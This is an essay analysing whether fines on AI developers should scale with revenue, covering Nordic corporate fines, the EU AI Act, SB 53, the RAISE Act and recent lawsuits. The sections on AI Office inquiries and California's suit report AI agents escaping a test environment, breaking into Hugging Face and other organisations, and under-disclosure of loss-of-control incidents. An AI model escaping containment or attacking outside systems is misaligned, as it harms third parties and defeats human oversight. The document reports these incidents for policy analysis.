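Finland's speeding data include few millionaires and no companies, so anyone who cites day-fines to support revenue-linked AI fines is assuming that large companies resemble rich people. The resemblance is weak because people and companies lose money in different ways.

### What changes when a company pays

The economic case for higher fines on rich drivers is that a dollar matters less to someone who has more money. A company has no wellbeing, and what it gains from breaking a rule is usually money, so a dollar of fine cancels a dollar of gain however much money the company already has. A company is therefore more like Friedman's thief, who gets the same $100 whether he is rich or poor, than like a speeding driver.

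Suppose an AI developer can save $2 million by skipping a required safety test, and the regulator catches one violation in ten. With a fine of $10 million, the expected penalty is $1 million, so a company that cares only about profit skips the test whether its annual revenue is $200 million or $200 billion. With a fine of $30 million, the expected penalty is $3 million, so it runs the test at either revenue.

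The equal-burden argument doesn't transfer either, because the loss falls on the company's owners, who may be rich or poor. A $600 million fine on a company worth $2 trillion should lower its share price by about 0.03 per cent. A nurse with $10,000 of the shares in her pension would lose $3, and a founder with $100 billion would lose $30 million. A small developer owned entirely by one billionaire would get a much smaller fine under a revenue scale. Some of the cost may also fall on customers or employees, and revenue doesn't measure how rich they are.

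One exception is a young company that can't borrow and would have to close if it lost $5 million. It is probably not indifferent to risk, though Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, call it natural to assume that firms and their managers are. It is in much the same position as the driver who misses the rent because of a ticket. But its difficulty comes from having little cash and no credit, and companies with high revenue can have that problem too.

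### How Sweden and Finland fine companies

Sweden and Finland don't use day-fines for companies. A Swedish court that imposes a corporate fine (*företagsbot*) first sets a base amount of between 5,000 and 10 million kronor (Svensk författningssamling). The amount depends on how serious the offence was, how much harm or danger it caused, how it relates to the business, and whether the company has been fined before. Sweden keeps no register of corporate fines, so prosecutors may not know about earlier ones. If an offence did little damage but could easily have done much more, the court should base the amount on the risk, according to guidance from the Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten, 2024).

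For most companies the base amount is the fine, and their finances don't normally affect it. Before 2020 this was true of all companies, so none could pay more than 10 million kronor, or just over €900,000. A reform then raised the ceiling to 500 million kronor for larger companies whose offences are especially blameworthy, as a document from Riksdagen explains. If the base amount is at least 500,000 kronor, the court now multiplies it by a factor that depends on the company's equity, meaning its assets minus its debts. For the gravest offences, with a base amount of 10 million kronor, the guidance leads to roughly these maximum fines:

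| Company's equity (kronor) | Highest factor | Highest fine (kronor) | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 20 million | 20% |
| 5 billion | 5 | 50 million | 1% |
| 25 billion | 8 | 80 million | 0.3% |
| Just over 70 billion | 50 | 500 million | 0.7% |
| 700 billion | 50 | 500 million | 0.07% |

Larger companies pay more, but their fines are far from proportional to their equity. Prosecutors look only at the legal entity that committed the offence, not at the rest of its corporate group. They may occasionally use a lower factor if the company's assets are tied up in, for example, a production plant. An AI company with its money in data centres could presumably argue for a lower factor too.

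Swedish courts have rarely needed the higher ceiling, at least for accidents at work. In 2021 the average corporate fine for work-environment offences was 295,000 kronor and the largest was 3 million, according to Norstedts Juridik's *Företagsbot*. Prosecutors still think some corporate crime is profitable. Åklagarmyndigheten's *En skärpt miljöstraffrätt och ett effektivt sanktionssystem* (2025) describes environmental crime as attractive to criminals because the profits are large, the risk of detection is low and the penalties are fairly mild.

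Finland's general ceiling for corporate fines is €850,000. Courts imposed only 40 to 60 of these fines a year between 2015 and 2019, and the average was €10,000 to €20,000, according to *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle laiksi rikoslain muuttamisesta* (2026) by Teknologiateollisuus, a technology industry association. The largest fine the association knows of is €500,000, and it concludes that Finland doesn't need a higher ceiling. The small fines could also mean that Finnish courts are too lenient, in which case a higher ceiling might not change much by itself.

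Finland has to raise its ceiling on company fines for some offences anyway. Under the EU's 2024 directive on environmental crime, each country must set the maximum company fine for the most serious offences at 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or more, or at €40 million or more, whichever it chooses. For less serious offences the figures are 3 per cent and €24 million.

The draft bill from Finland's justice ministry (Oikeusministeriö), *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av strafflagen* (2026), uses both a fixed cap and a percentage of turnover. Most companies could pay between €2,000 and €3 million for any offence that carries a corporate fine. Very large ones could pay up to €40 million, but no more than 5 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The maximum would therefore be €10 million for a very large company with a turnover of €200 million, and €40 million,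 or 0.2 per cent of turnover, for one with a turnover of €20 billion. The percentage limit lowers the maximum only for very large companies with a turnover below €800 million, and above that the maximum stays at €40 million.

Lund (2026), in *Ympäristörikosdirektiivin täytäntöönpano*, summarises the responses to the draft. The main employers' federation, EK, objects that turnover is not the best measure of a company's profitability or what it can afford, and prefers solvency and financial results. EK also thinks the fine could depend on how a corporate group happens to organise its business. The finance ministry asks what would count as turnover for a municipality, which can also receive a corporate fine. The environmental organisation WWF wants the maximum fine for very large companies to be 10 per cent of turnover, as in EU competition law.

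### Reasons to scale anyway

EK's objection is about what companies can afford, but the better reasons for linking fines to revenue are based on what companies gain and whom they harm.

Larger companies often gain more from the same violation. If breaking a rule adds 1 per cent to sales, it brings in $2 million for a company with revenue of $200 million and $2 billion for one with revenue of $200 billion. A fixed fine that deters the small company would be far too low to deter the large one. Revenue is a reasonable stand-in for gain in this case, but a poor one if the violation saves every company about the same amount, as skipping the $2 million test does.

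Developers with more revenue can also harm more people. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does more damage with 500 million users than with 50,000, and revenue tends to rise with the number of users. The link between revenue and harm is much weaker for the worst accidents. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, one user is enough, and a developer that lets anyone download its model for free may have hardly any revenue.

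Violations may be harder to detect inside a large organisation, and under the earlier formula, F = H / p, halving the probability of detection doubles the right fine. But large companies also have more employees who might talk to a regulator and more journalists watching them. I don't see why revenue would be a good guide to which effect is larger.

A fixed maximum fine also deters companies less as they grow. The police in southwest Finland told the justice ministry that even the largest possible corporate fine might hardly be noticeable in a big company's finances. According to another response in Lund's summary, Finland's scale for corporate fines has not gone up in 30 years. A fine set as a percentage of revenue rises with the economy without new legislation, which was one of Finland's reasons for day-fines in 1921. But this is mainly an argument against low maximums, which a legislature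 could also avoid by setting a very high fixed maximum or none.

The remaining reason for scaling fines with revenue is attention, and it is the closest parallel to the rich driver who shrugs at a parking ticket. A manager who decides to skip a safety test doesn't pay the fine personally, so the fine changes that manager's behaviour only if someone more senior notices the loss and acts on it. In a company with revenue of $200 billion, the legal department might settle a $1 million fine without the board discussing it, while investors would want an explanation for a $2 billion fine. This seems plausible to me, but it depends on how organisations work, not on revenue being a proxy for gain or harm. Whether a fine gets noticed may also depend on its size relative to a division's budget rather than the whole company's revenue.

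Legislators can act on more than one of these reasons. Germany's 2026 reform of corporate fines lists size and profitability among the factors authorities should consider, according to Mondaq's *Germany raises corporate fine caps and formalises corporate assessment criteria*.

### Two developers and seven possible bases

Suppose two companies skip the same required safety test and release similar AI models a month early. One is a profitable conglomerate that also sells phones, advertising and cloud computing. The other is a fast-growing start-up that sells only access to its model and loses money. The early release is worth more to the start-up, because the start-up depends entirely on its model and is taking customers from competitors.

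| Possible base for the fine | Conglomerate | Start-up | Conglomerate's fine compared with start-up's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover last year | $200 billion | $4 billion | 50 times as large |
| Turnover from the AI model last year | $5 billion | $4 billion | 1.25 times |
| Profit last year | $50 billion | −$6 billion | Start-up pays nothing |
| Market value | $2 trillion | $200 billion | 10 times |
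| Cost of training the model | $1 billion | $1 billion | The same |
| Gain from the violation | $150 million | $400 million | About three-eighths |
| Expected harm | $50 million | $50 million | The same |

If the fine is 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, the conglomerate pays $2 billion and the start-up pays $40 million. If the regulator catches half of these violations, the expected penalties are $1 billion and $20 million. The conglomerate would do the test, but the start-up would skip it because it gains 20 times what it expects to pay. To deter the start-up, the fine would have to be more than $800 million, or 20 per cent of its turnover last year.

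Worldwide turnover has the advantage of appearing in the audited accounts and being hard to hide. Turnover from the product is closer to the gain, but someone has to calculate it. If the conglomerate puts its model into its search engine, it isn't obvious how much of the advertising revenue to attribute to the model. A model that a company uses only internally has no turnover, but it could still be dangerous.

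Overall profit is the worst of the seven for this purpose. The start-up would pay nothing for any violation until it became profitable, and a company can reduce its reported profit by spending more on research. Market value, unlike turnover, reflects expected growth. But a listed company's value changes every day, and for a private company the best available figure may come from a funding round a year ago.

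Training cost has some appeal as a basis for fines because more expensive models tend to be more capable. California's law also already uses the amount of computing to decide which developers it covers. But a company that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would get a smaller fine, and regulators would depend heavily on the company's own figures.

A violation pays when g > p × F, where g is the company's gain. Becker's formula uses the harm from the violation rather than the gain. Both are hard to measure. To estimate the gain, a regulator would need to know how much a month's head start was worth, perhaps from the company's sales forecasts. Estimating the harm requires the probability of an accident that may never have happened before.

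Some laws calculate the maximum fine in several ways and use the highest figure. Sweden's financial regulator can fine a bank up to 10 per cent of its turnover, twice the profit from the violation or €5 million, whichever is highest. Under that rule the start-up's maximum would be $800 million, because twice its gain is more than 10 per cent of its turnover. The expected fine would equal the gain if the regulator caught half of such violations and always imposed the maximum.

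### When revenue quadruples

Suppose the start-up's turnover was $4 billion last year and is $16 billion this year, when it skips the test. A ceiling of 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover would be $120 million, a quarter of the $480 million it would be if based on this year's turnover.

The ceiling depends on which year counts as "previous". The Finnish draft uses the financial year before the one in which the court sets the fine, and investigations can take years. If the start-up's revenue quadruples again next year, to $64 billion, and the decision comes the year after that, the ceiling is $1.92 billion. The slow investigation has made the ceiling 16 times as high for the same violation. If a company's sales are collapsing, delay lowers the ceiling.

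Turnover can also overstate what a company is able to pay. If the start-up spends $24 billion this year to earn $16 billion, it loses $8 billion and has no profit from which to pay a $480 million fine. Under a turnover scale, a company with the same turnover and a 25 per cent profit margin would face the same fine but have $4 billion in profit to pay it from.

The start-up may still find the money easily if investors have just given it $30 billion. Sweden's use of equity works better here, since new money from shareholders increases it and losses reduce it. Under Åklagarmyndigheten's guidance, prosecutors can also use older accounts if a company shows that temporary circumstances distorted its latest figure.

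### Higher prices and uneven fines

Bageri and fellow economists studied revenue-based fines for cartels, groups of competitors that agree to keep prices high. The European Commission sets these fines by starting from up to 30 per cent of a company's annual sales in the affected market, adjusting for how long the cartel lasted and other circumstances, and capping the total at 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The economists argue that both uses of revenue have bad side effects.

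One is that a cartel that expects a fine on its sales may raise its prices even further. Let R(Q) be the revenue from selling a quantity Q, c the cost of producing each unit, p the probability of a fine and s the share of revenue that the fine takes. If the authority catches the cartel only after it has made all its sales, the expected profit is

(1 − p × s) × R(Q) − c × Q

The cartel does best by selling until the revenue from one more unit, R′(Q), has fallen to

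R′(Q) = c / (1 − p × s)

Without a fine, the cartel would sell until the revenue from one more sale, R′(Q), equals the cost of making it, c. A fine on revenue is charged before that cost is deducted, so some sales that were barely worthwhile become unprofitable. The fine therefore has the same effect as a rise in production costs, and the cartel sells less at a higher price. A fine on profit takes the same share of profit at every price, so the most profitable price doesn't change.

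In one of the paper's simulations, customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs 30 to make. A cartel that faces no fine charges 65. If it faces a 40 per cent chance of a fine of 30 per cent of revenue, it acts as though each unit cost about 34.1 and charges about 67.05. The higher price reduces customers' benefit, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, by a further 11 per cent from its level at 65.

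This happens only if the fine is too small to stop the cartel and managers consider possible fines when they set prices. Bageri and colleagues acknowledge that managers may not think that far ahead, but think rising fines and stricter enforcement make them more likely to. For AI safety rules, the effect would probably be tiny. If a developer expects a one-in-ten chance of losing 3 per cent of its revenue, the price in the same example rises from 65 to about 65.05. If serving another customer costs nothing, the price doesn't change.

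The unevenness between companies seems more relevant to AI. The paper compares revenue with profit at four companies the Commission had fined for taking part in cartels. The last column shows what a fine of 1 per cent of revenue would mean for each.

| Company | Revenue per unit of profit | Share of annual profit taken by a fine of 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nippon Electric Glass | 5.8 | 6% |
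| ExxonMobil | 12 | 12% |
| Unipetrol | 91.7 | 92% |
| Panasonic | 117.4 | 117% |

Bageri and colleagues' comparison shows that the same percentage of revenue is a much heavier burden for some companies than for others. This undermines the idea that revenue is to companies what income is to people. They also conclude that one company could pay 20 times as much as another for the same illegal profit, merely because its margin is lower. Their example doesn't quite establish this, because Panasonic's overall margin is a poor guide to how much it earned by fixing the prices of refrigerator compressors, which is the gain a fine has to exceed.

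The economists also ask "why for God's sake" a diversified firm should face a higher maximum fine than a specialised one. The higher maximum could in principle deter companies from entering new markets, though the economists doubt that it deters many. The same question applies to the two AI developers, since revenue from phones and advertising accounts for most of the conglomerate's maximum fine.

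Revenue is easy to look up and illegal profit isn't, which is a practical reason to base fines on revenue. Bageri and colleagues reply that courts already estimate illegal profits when a cartel's victims sue for damages. American law also makes the maximum cartel fine depend partly on the gain or loss, so basing fines on revenue would save little work there. Their reply is sound for cartels, because an economist can compare the cartel's price with the price in a competitive market. No such comparison exists for a skipped safety test, so the practical case for using revenue is stronger for AI than for the offences in the paper, even though revenue is no better a measure of the gain.

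### Fines that a company can't pay

Even a fine that matched the harm would fail if the company couldn't pay it. Suppose a developer has assets of $200 million, and its model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a $10 billion accident unless the developer takes a $5 million precaution. The precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the company ought to take it. But the company can't lose more than $200 million, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing that costs it only $2 million on average. It therefore saves money by skipping the precaution, even if the fine for the accident is doubled to $20 billion.

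The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It is the company version of the poor man with a van-load of paint, and it means that a company's wealth does affect deterrence. A developer with $20 billion in assets could pay for the whole accident, so a $10 billion fine would persuade it to take the precaution. That supports larger fines for companies that can pay them, but again only up to H / p. The relevant measure is assets, because a company with high turnover may own very little.

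Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof deliberately. A developer can borrow heavily and pay the money out to its shareholders, or put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Sweden seems to encourage this by considering only the legal entity being fined. A subsidiary with 50 million kronor of equity pays at most twice the base amount, even if its parent company has 100 billion. The Finnish draft counts the turnover of companies that the offender controls, but not that of its parent company. Under parts of EU law, the fine can depend on the turnover of the whole undertaking, an economic unit that often includes the parent.

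Legislators sometimes limit fines to avoid bankrupting companies, partly because each bankruptcy may leave a market with one fewer competitor. Bageri and colleagues reply that this argument ignores the violations that the threat of bankruptcy would deter elsewhere. They add that new owners can take over a bankrupt firm and run it more honestly, and that protecting indebted firms from large fines encourages firms to take on debt. If an AI developer went bankrupt, its new owners would also get its models, and might be less careful with them than the previous owners were.

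As with the substandard chemical tank, fining the dangerous act itself avoids much of the problem. If inspectors catch one in ten companies that skip a $5 million precaution, a fine of just over $50 million makes taking the precaution cheaper than skipping it, and a developer with $200 million in assets can pay that fine.

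## What penalties do AI laws set for frontier developers?

The EU's AI Act allows a fine large enough to make that $5 million precaution worth taking, at least for a developer with about $2 billion in revenue. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove about fifty violations for its fines to add up to that much. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets fines similar to California's.

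### The EU's two sets of fines

Article 99 of the AI Act covers AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Article 101 covers the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on. OpenAI sells both its models and a chatbot, ChatGPT, so it could be fined under either article. The maximum fines below come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act.

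| Violation | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover | Turnover above which the percentage is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (Article 99) | €35 million | 7% | €500 million |
| Most other duties for AI systems (Article 99) | €15 million | 3% | €500 million |
| Misleading or incomplete answers to authorities (Article 99) | €7.5 million | 1% | €750 million |
| Violations by providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million | 3% | €500 million |

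For most companies, the ceiling is whichever of the two amounts is higher. If T is a model provider's worldwide turnover, its ceiling is

max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million rather than €3 million. The ceiling is the same for every company with a turnover below €500 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. Finland's €200 minimum for income-based speeding tickets is likewise a larger share of income for low earners. But Finnish drivers have to pay at least the €200, while the Commission may fine a small company much less than €15 million.

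The 7 per cent tier is for practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and some kinds of harmful manipulation. Since 2 December 2026 the bans also cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the bans can apply to a system that wasn't designed to make such images if they are a foreseeable result and the developer has no reasonable safeguards against them. A frontier developer with a general image generator could therefore face the highest tier.

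A company that misleads the Commission about a general-purpose model risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its turnover, compared with up to 1 per cent for misleading a national authority about an AI system. The higher fine, set by Article 101, applies only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

### The rule for small firms

For small and medium-sized enterprises (roughly, firms with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover), Article 99 uses the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. The 2026 amendments added a category of "small mid-cap" firms, which are too big to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in total assets. The lower amount applies to these firms too, except in fines for prohibited practices.

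Article 101 has no such rule. This produces some odd ceilings, shown here for three invented companies:

| | Small firm, €20 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million | Large company, €10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €1.4 million | €35 million | €700 million |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €600,000 | €3 million | €300 million |
| Misleading answers to authorities | €200,000 | €1 million | €100 million |
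| Violations by a general-purpose model provider | €15 million | €15 million | €300 million |

If the small firm builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, its maximum fine for most violations is €600,000. If it trains its own general-purpose model, the maximum for violations in that role is €15 million, which is three-quarters of its annual turnover. The Commission would probably impose much less, because fines have to be proportionate, but Article 101 doesn't set a lower maximum for small companies.

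### Whose turnover counts, and for which year

Suppose a research subsidiary with a turnover of €200 million trains a model, and its corporate group has a turnover of €300 billion. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts and €9 billion if the group's does.

*EU AI Act unpacked #11*, by the law firm Freshfields, interprets the relevant turnover as that of the whole corporate group worldwide. This reading is clearest for Article 99, which uses the turnover of the "undertaking" and so can include the parent company's. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the model's provider. A company whose provider is a small subsidiary could therefore argue that the difference in wording matters, and the EU courts have not yet ruled on the question.

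Both articles use turnover in "the preceding financial year" without specifying which event that year must precede. In competition cases, the Commission uses the year before its decision. If it did the same here, a slow investigation could again raise the maximum fine for a growing developer.

### From the ceiling to an actual fine

Neither article sets a minimum fine or a formula like Finland's. Authorities applying Article 99 must consider the relevant circumstances, including how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. They must also consider whether the company acted deliberately, cooperated, reported the problem itself or tried to limit the harm, and whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct.

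The list also includes the company's size, turnover and market share, so turnover can affect an Article 99 fine twice, first through the ceiling and then through the amount below it. Another factor is "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided", which is close to the gain, g, in the deterrence formula g > p × F. The probability of detection, p, isn't on the list. The closest factor is how the authority learned of the violation, since a company that reports itself can expect a smaller fine. That gives companies a reason to report violations but doesn't make fines larger for violations that are hard to detect.

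The list of factors for model providers is much shorter. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, an online version of the amended text, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, along with proportionality and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. It doesn't have to consider the provider's gain, but fines must be "dissuasive", which gives it a reason to consider both gain and the chance of detection. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

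### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks and, if necessary, seek to have a model restricted or withdrawn. The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice and keeps these powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

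The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that requests went to more than 30 recipients on 1 September. This may be a second batch or a less accurate account of the first.

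Two of the inquiries concern attacks by AI agents on outside organisations. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

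The Act may not cover these incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the test environments outside the AI Office's authority. But Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development of those models as well as from their sale and use. If those lawyers are right, the maximum fine for the break-in itself is zero, whatever OpenAI's turnover, though the company could still owe a fine for misleading the Commission about it.

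As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine under Article 101. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The rules on fining procedure, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, have been in force only since 10 August. They cover how the Commission opens proceedings, shares its preliminary findings and gives the company access to the file. These steps are still to come, so a fine within the first year would be surprisingly quick.

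The office is also small, which limits how many violations it can find and prove. It had 140 staff earlier this year, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published on 24 July and in force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation kept the fine percentages the same. For frontier developers, the main change is who can impose the Article 99 fines.

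National authorities supervise most AI systems. Under the text in Council of the European Union (2026), the AI Office is now solely responsible, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The same office can therefore fine OpenAI over a model under Article 101 and over ChatGPT under Article 99. For these systems, the 3 per cent tier also covers violations that Article 99 doesn't list.

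The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on these companies until they comply, for example by answering an information request that it has made compulsory. The limit is 5 per cent of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. This presumably means average daily turnover, because 5 per cent of annual turnover every day would take all of it in 20 days. On that reading, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could owe about €1.4 million a day, and the total would match the maximum 3 per cent fine after about seven months. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalties but sets no rate for them, so the new power covers AI systems and not the models themselves.

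The AI Office can charge a company that broke the rules for the cost of its investigation, on top of the fine. Becker wanted fines to include this cost.

The amendments gave the AI Office five years to act on a violation, counted from the day a continuing violation ends. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under draft rules, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to ten years in total.

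Other amendments to the Act postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Nobody can be fined for breaking these duties until they take effect.

### Fixed maximums in California and New York

SB 53 and RAISE both set maximums in dollars.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
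|---|---|---|
| Maximum per violation | $1 million | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
| Companies that can owe a penalty | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same revenue threshold |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days in most cases | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

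Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own safety plan. The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties under the law, but they don't face these penalties. Revenue therefore determines whether a company can owe a penalty in California, but not the maximum penalty.

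The meaning of "per violation" in SB 53 could matter more than the $1 million maximum. Suppose a company's safety plan promises a risk assessment before each release, and the company releases three models without one. That looks like three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. But if the company skips weekly checks on one model for a year, it might have committed one violation or 52. SB 53 sets no daily rate and doesn't say how to count a continuing failure, so a court would have to decide.

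The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to cut both maximums by 90 per cent and bring the law closer to California's.

Legislators in both states also considered linking penalties to the cost of training a model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Early drafts of RAISE also based penalties on training cost. The $10 million and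 $30 million figures that replaced this approach match SB 1047's percentages for a model that cost $100 million to train, roughly the cheapest kind SB 1047 covered.

Penalties set as a percentage of training cost would have risen automatically as developers built more expensive models, but the fixed amounts will stay the same until the legislatures change them.

### Federal law and other countries

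The US Congress could override both state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and RAISE stand unless Congress or a court blocks them.

A federal penalty might not depend on revenue either. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. A month-long violation would cost up to $7.5 million, and a year-long one up to about $91 million. A daily penalty makes it expensive to let a violation continue, but the maximum rate would be the same for a company with $100 billion in revenue as for one with $1 billion.

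South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and sets general duties for AI and safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or around $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that neglects the safety duties first gets an order to correct the problem and owes a fine only if it ignores the order. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines.

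### The maximums beside the companies' revenue

The Commission would probably base a fine decided now on revenue from 2025, the latest full year for which figures are available. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $403 billion for that year. According to press reports, OpenAI's revenue was roughly $13 billion and Anthropic's was roughly $4.5 billion.

| Maximum | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
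|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue | $4.5 billion | $13 billion | $403 billion |
| EU, prohibited practice | $315 million (7%) | $910 million (7%) | $28.2 billion (7%) |
| EU, general-purpose model | $135 million (3%) | $390 million (3%) | $12.1 billion (3%) |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million (0.02%) | $1 million (0.008%) | $1 million (0.0002%) |
| RAISE, one repeat violation | $3 million (0.07%) | $3 million (0.02%) | $3 million (0.0007%) |
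| South Korea | $20,000 (0.0004%) | $20,000 (0.0002%) | $20,000 (0.000005%) |

At 2025 revenue rates, Anthropic took in $1 million about every two hours, OpenAI about every 40 minutes, and Alphabet in less than a minute and a half. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown very quickly since then, so their maximum EU fines will be much higher once they are based on 2026 revenue. The maximum fines in California and New York will stay the same.

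Deterrence depends on how these sums compare with the gain from a violation. The developer that saved $2 million by skipping a required test would profit in California even if the state always caught it, as long as the skipped test counted as one violation. With RAISE's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation, New York would have to catch it more than two times in three to make skipping the test unprofitable. If the Commission always imposed the maximum fine under Article 101, which is $390 million for OpenAI, a detection rate of just over 0.5 per cent would be enough.

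Even the EU's maximum fine can be too low to offset larger gains. The start-up in the earlier example gained $400 million by releasing its model a month early. If a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue made the same gain, it would still keep a small part of it after paying the highest possible fine under Article 101.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and of misleading people about it. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days.

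Bonta relies on general laws that long predate frontier AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies he wants:

- court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance
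- a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of any profits from the violations

The list doesn't include SB 53's $1 million penalties, possibly because SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only when it kills or injures someone, and the break-in did neither. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law.

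Whether a $2,500 penalty matters to a company with billions in revenue depends on how many violations the court counts. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every Californian who read a misleading safety promise, and a million had read one, the total would be $5 billion.

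A small fixed penalty per violation can add up to a large total when a company deceives many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising statute. Fixed penalties per violation work less well for a single dangerous experiment, which may count as only one violation however many people it puts at risk.

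The claim for profits directly targets OpenAI's gain, but that gain may be small or hard to identify. The company didn't earn anything from the attack on Hugging Face. It may have saved money and time by using weaker safeguards, and a court would have to decide whether such savings count as profits. Having to give up the whole gain wouldn't by itself deter a company that expected the state to miss some violations.

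OpenAI disputes the accusations. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident. If a court treated such reports as evidence of more violations, other developers would have a reason to publish less.

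Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT's public safety risks. The suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law, plus damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's maximum is four times California's $2,500, but in both states the total penalty depends mostly on how many violations the court finds.

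## Have turnover-linked fines deterred large companies?

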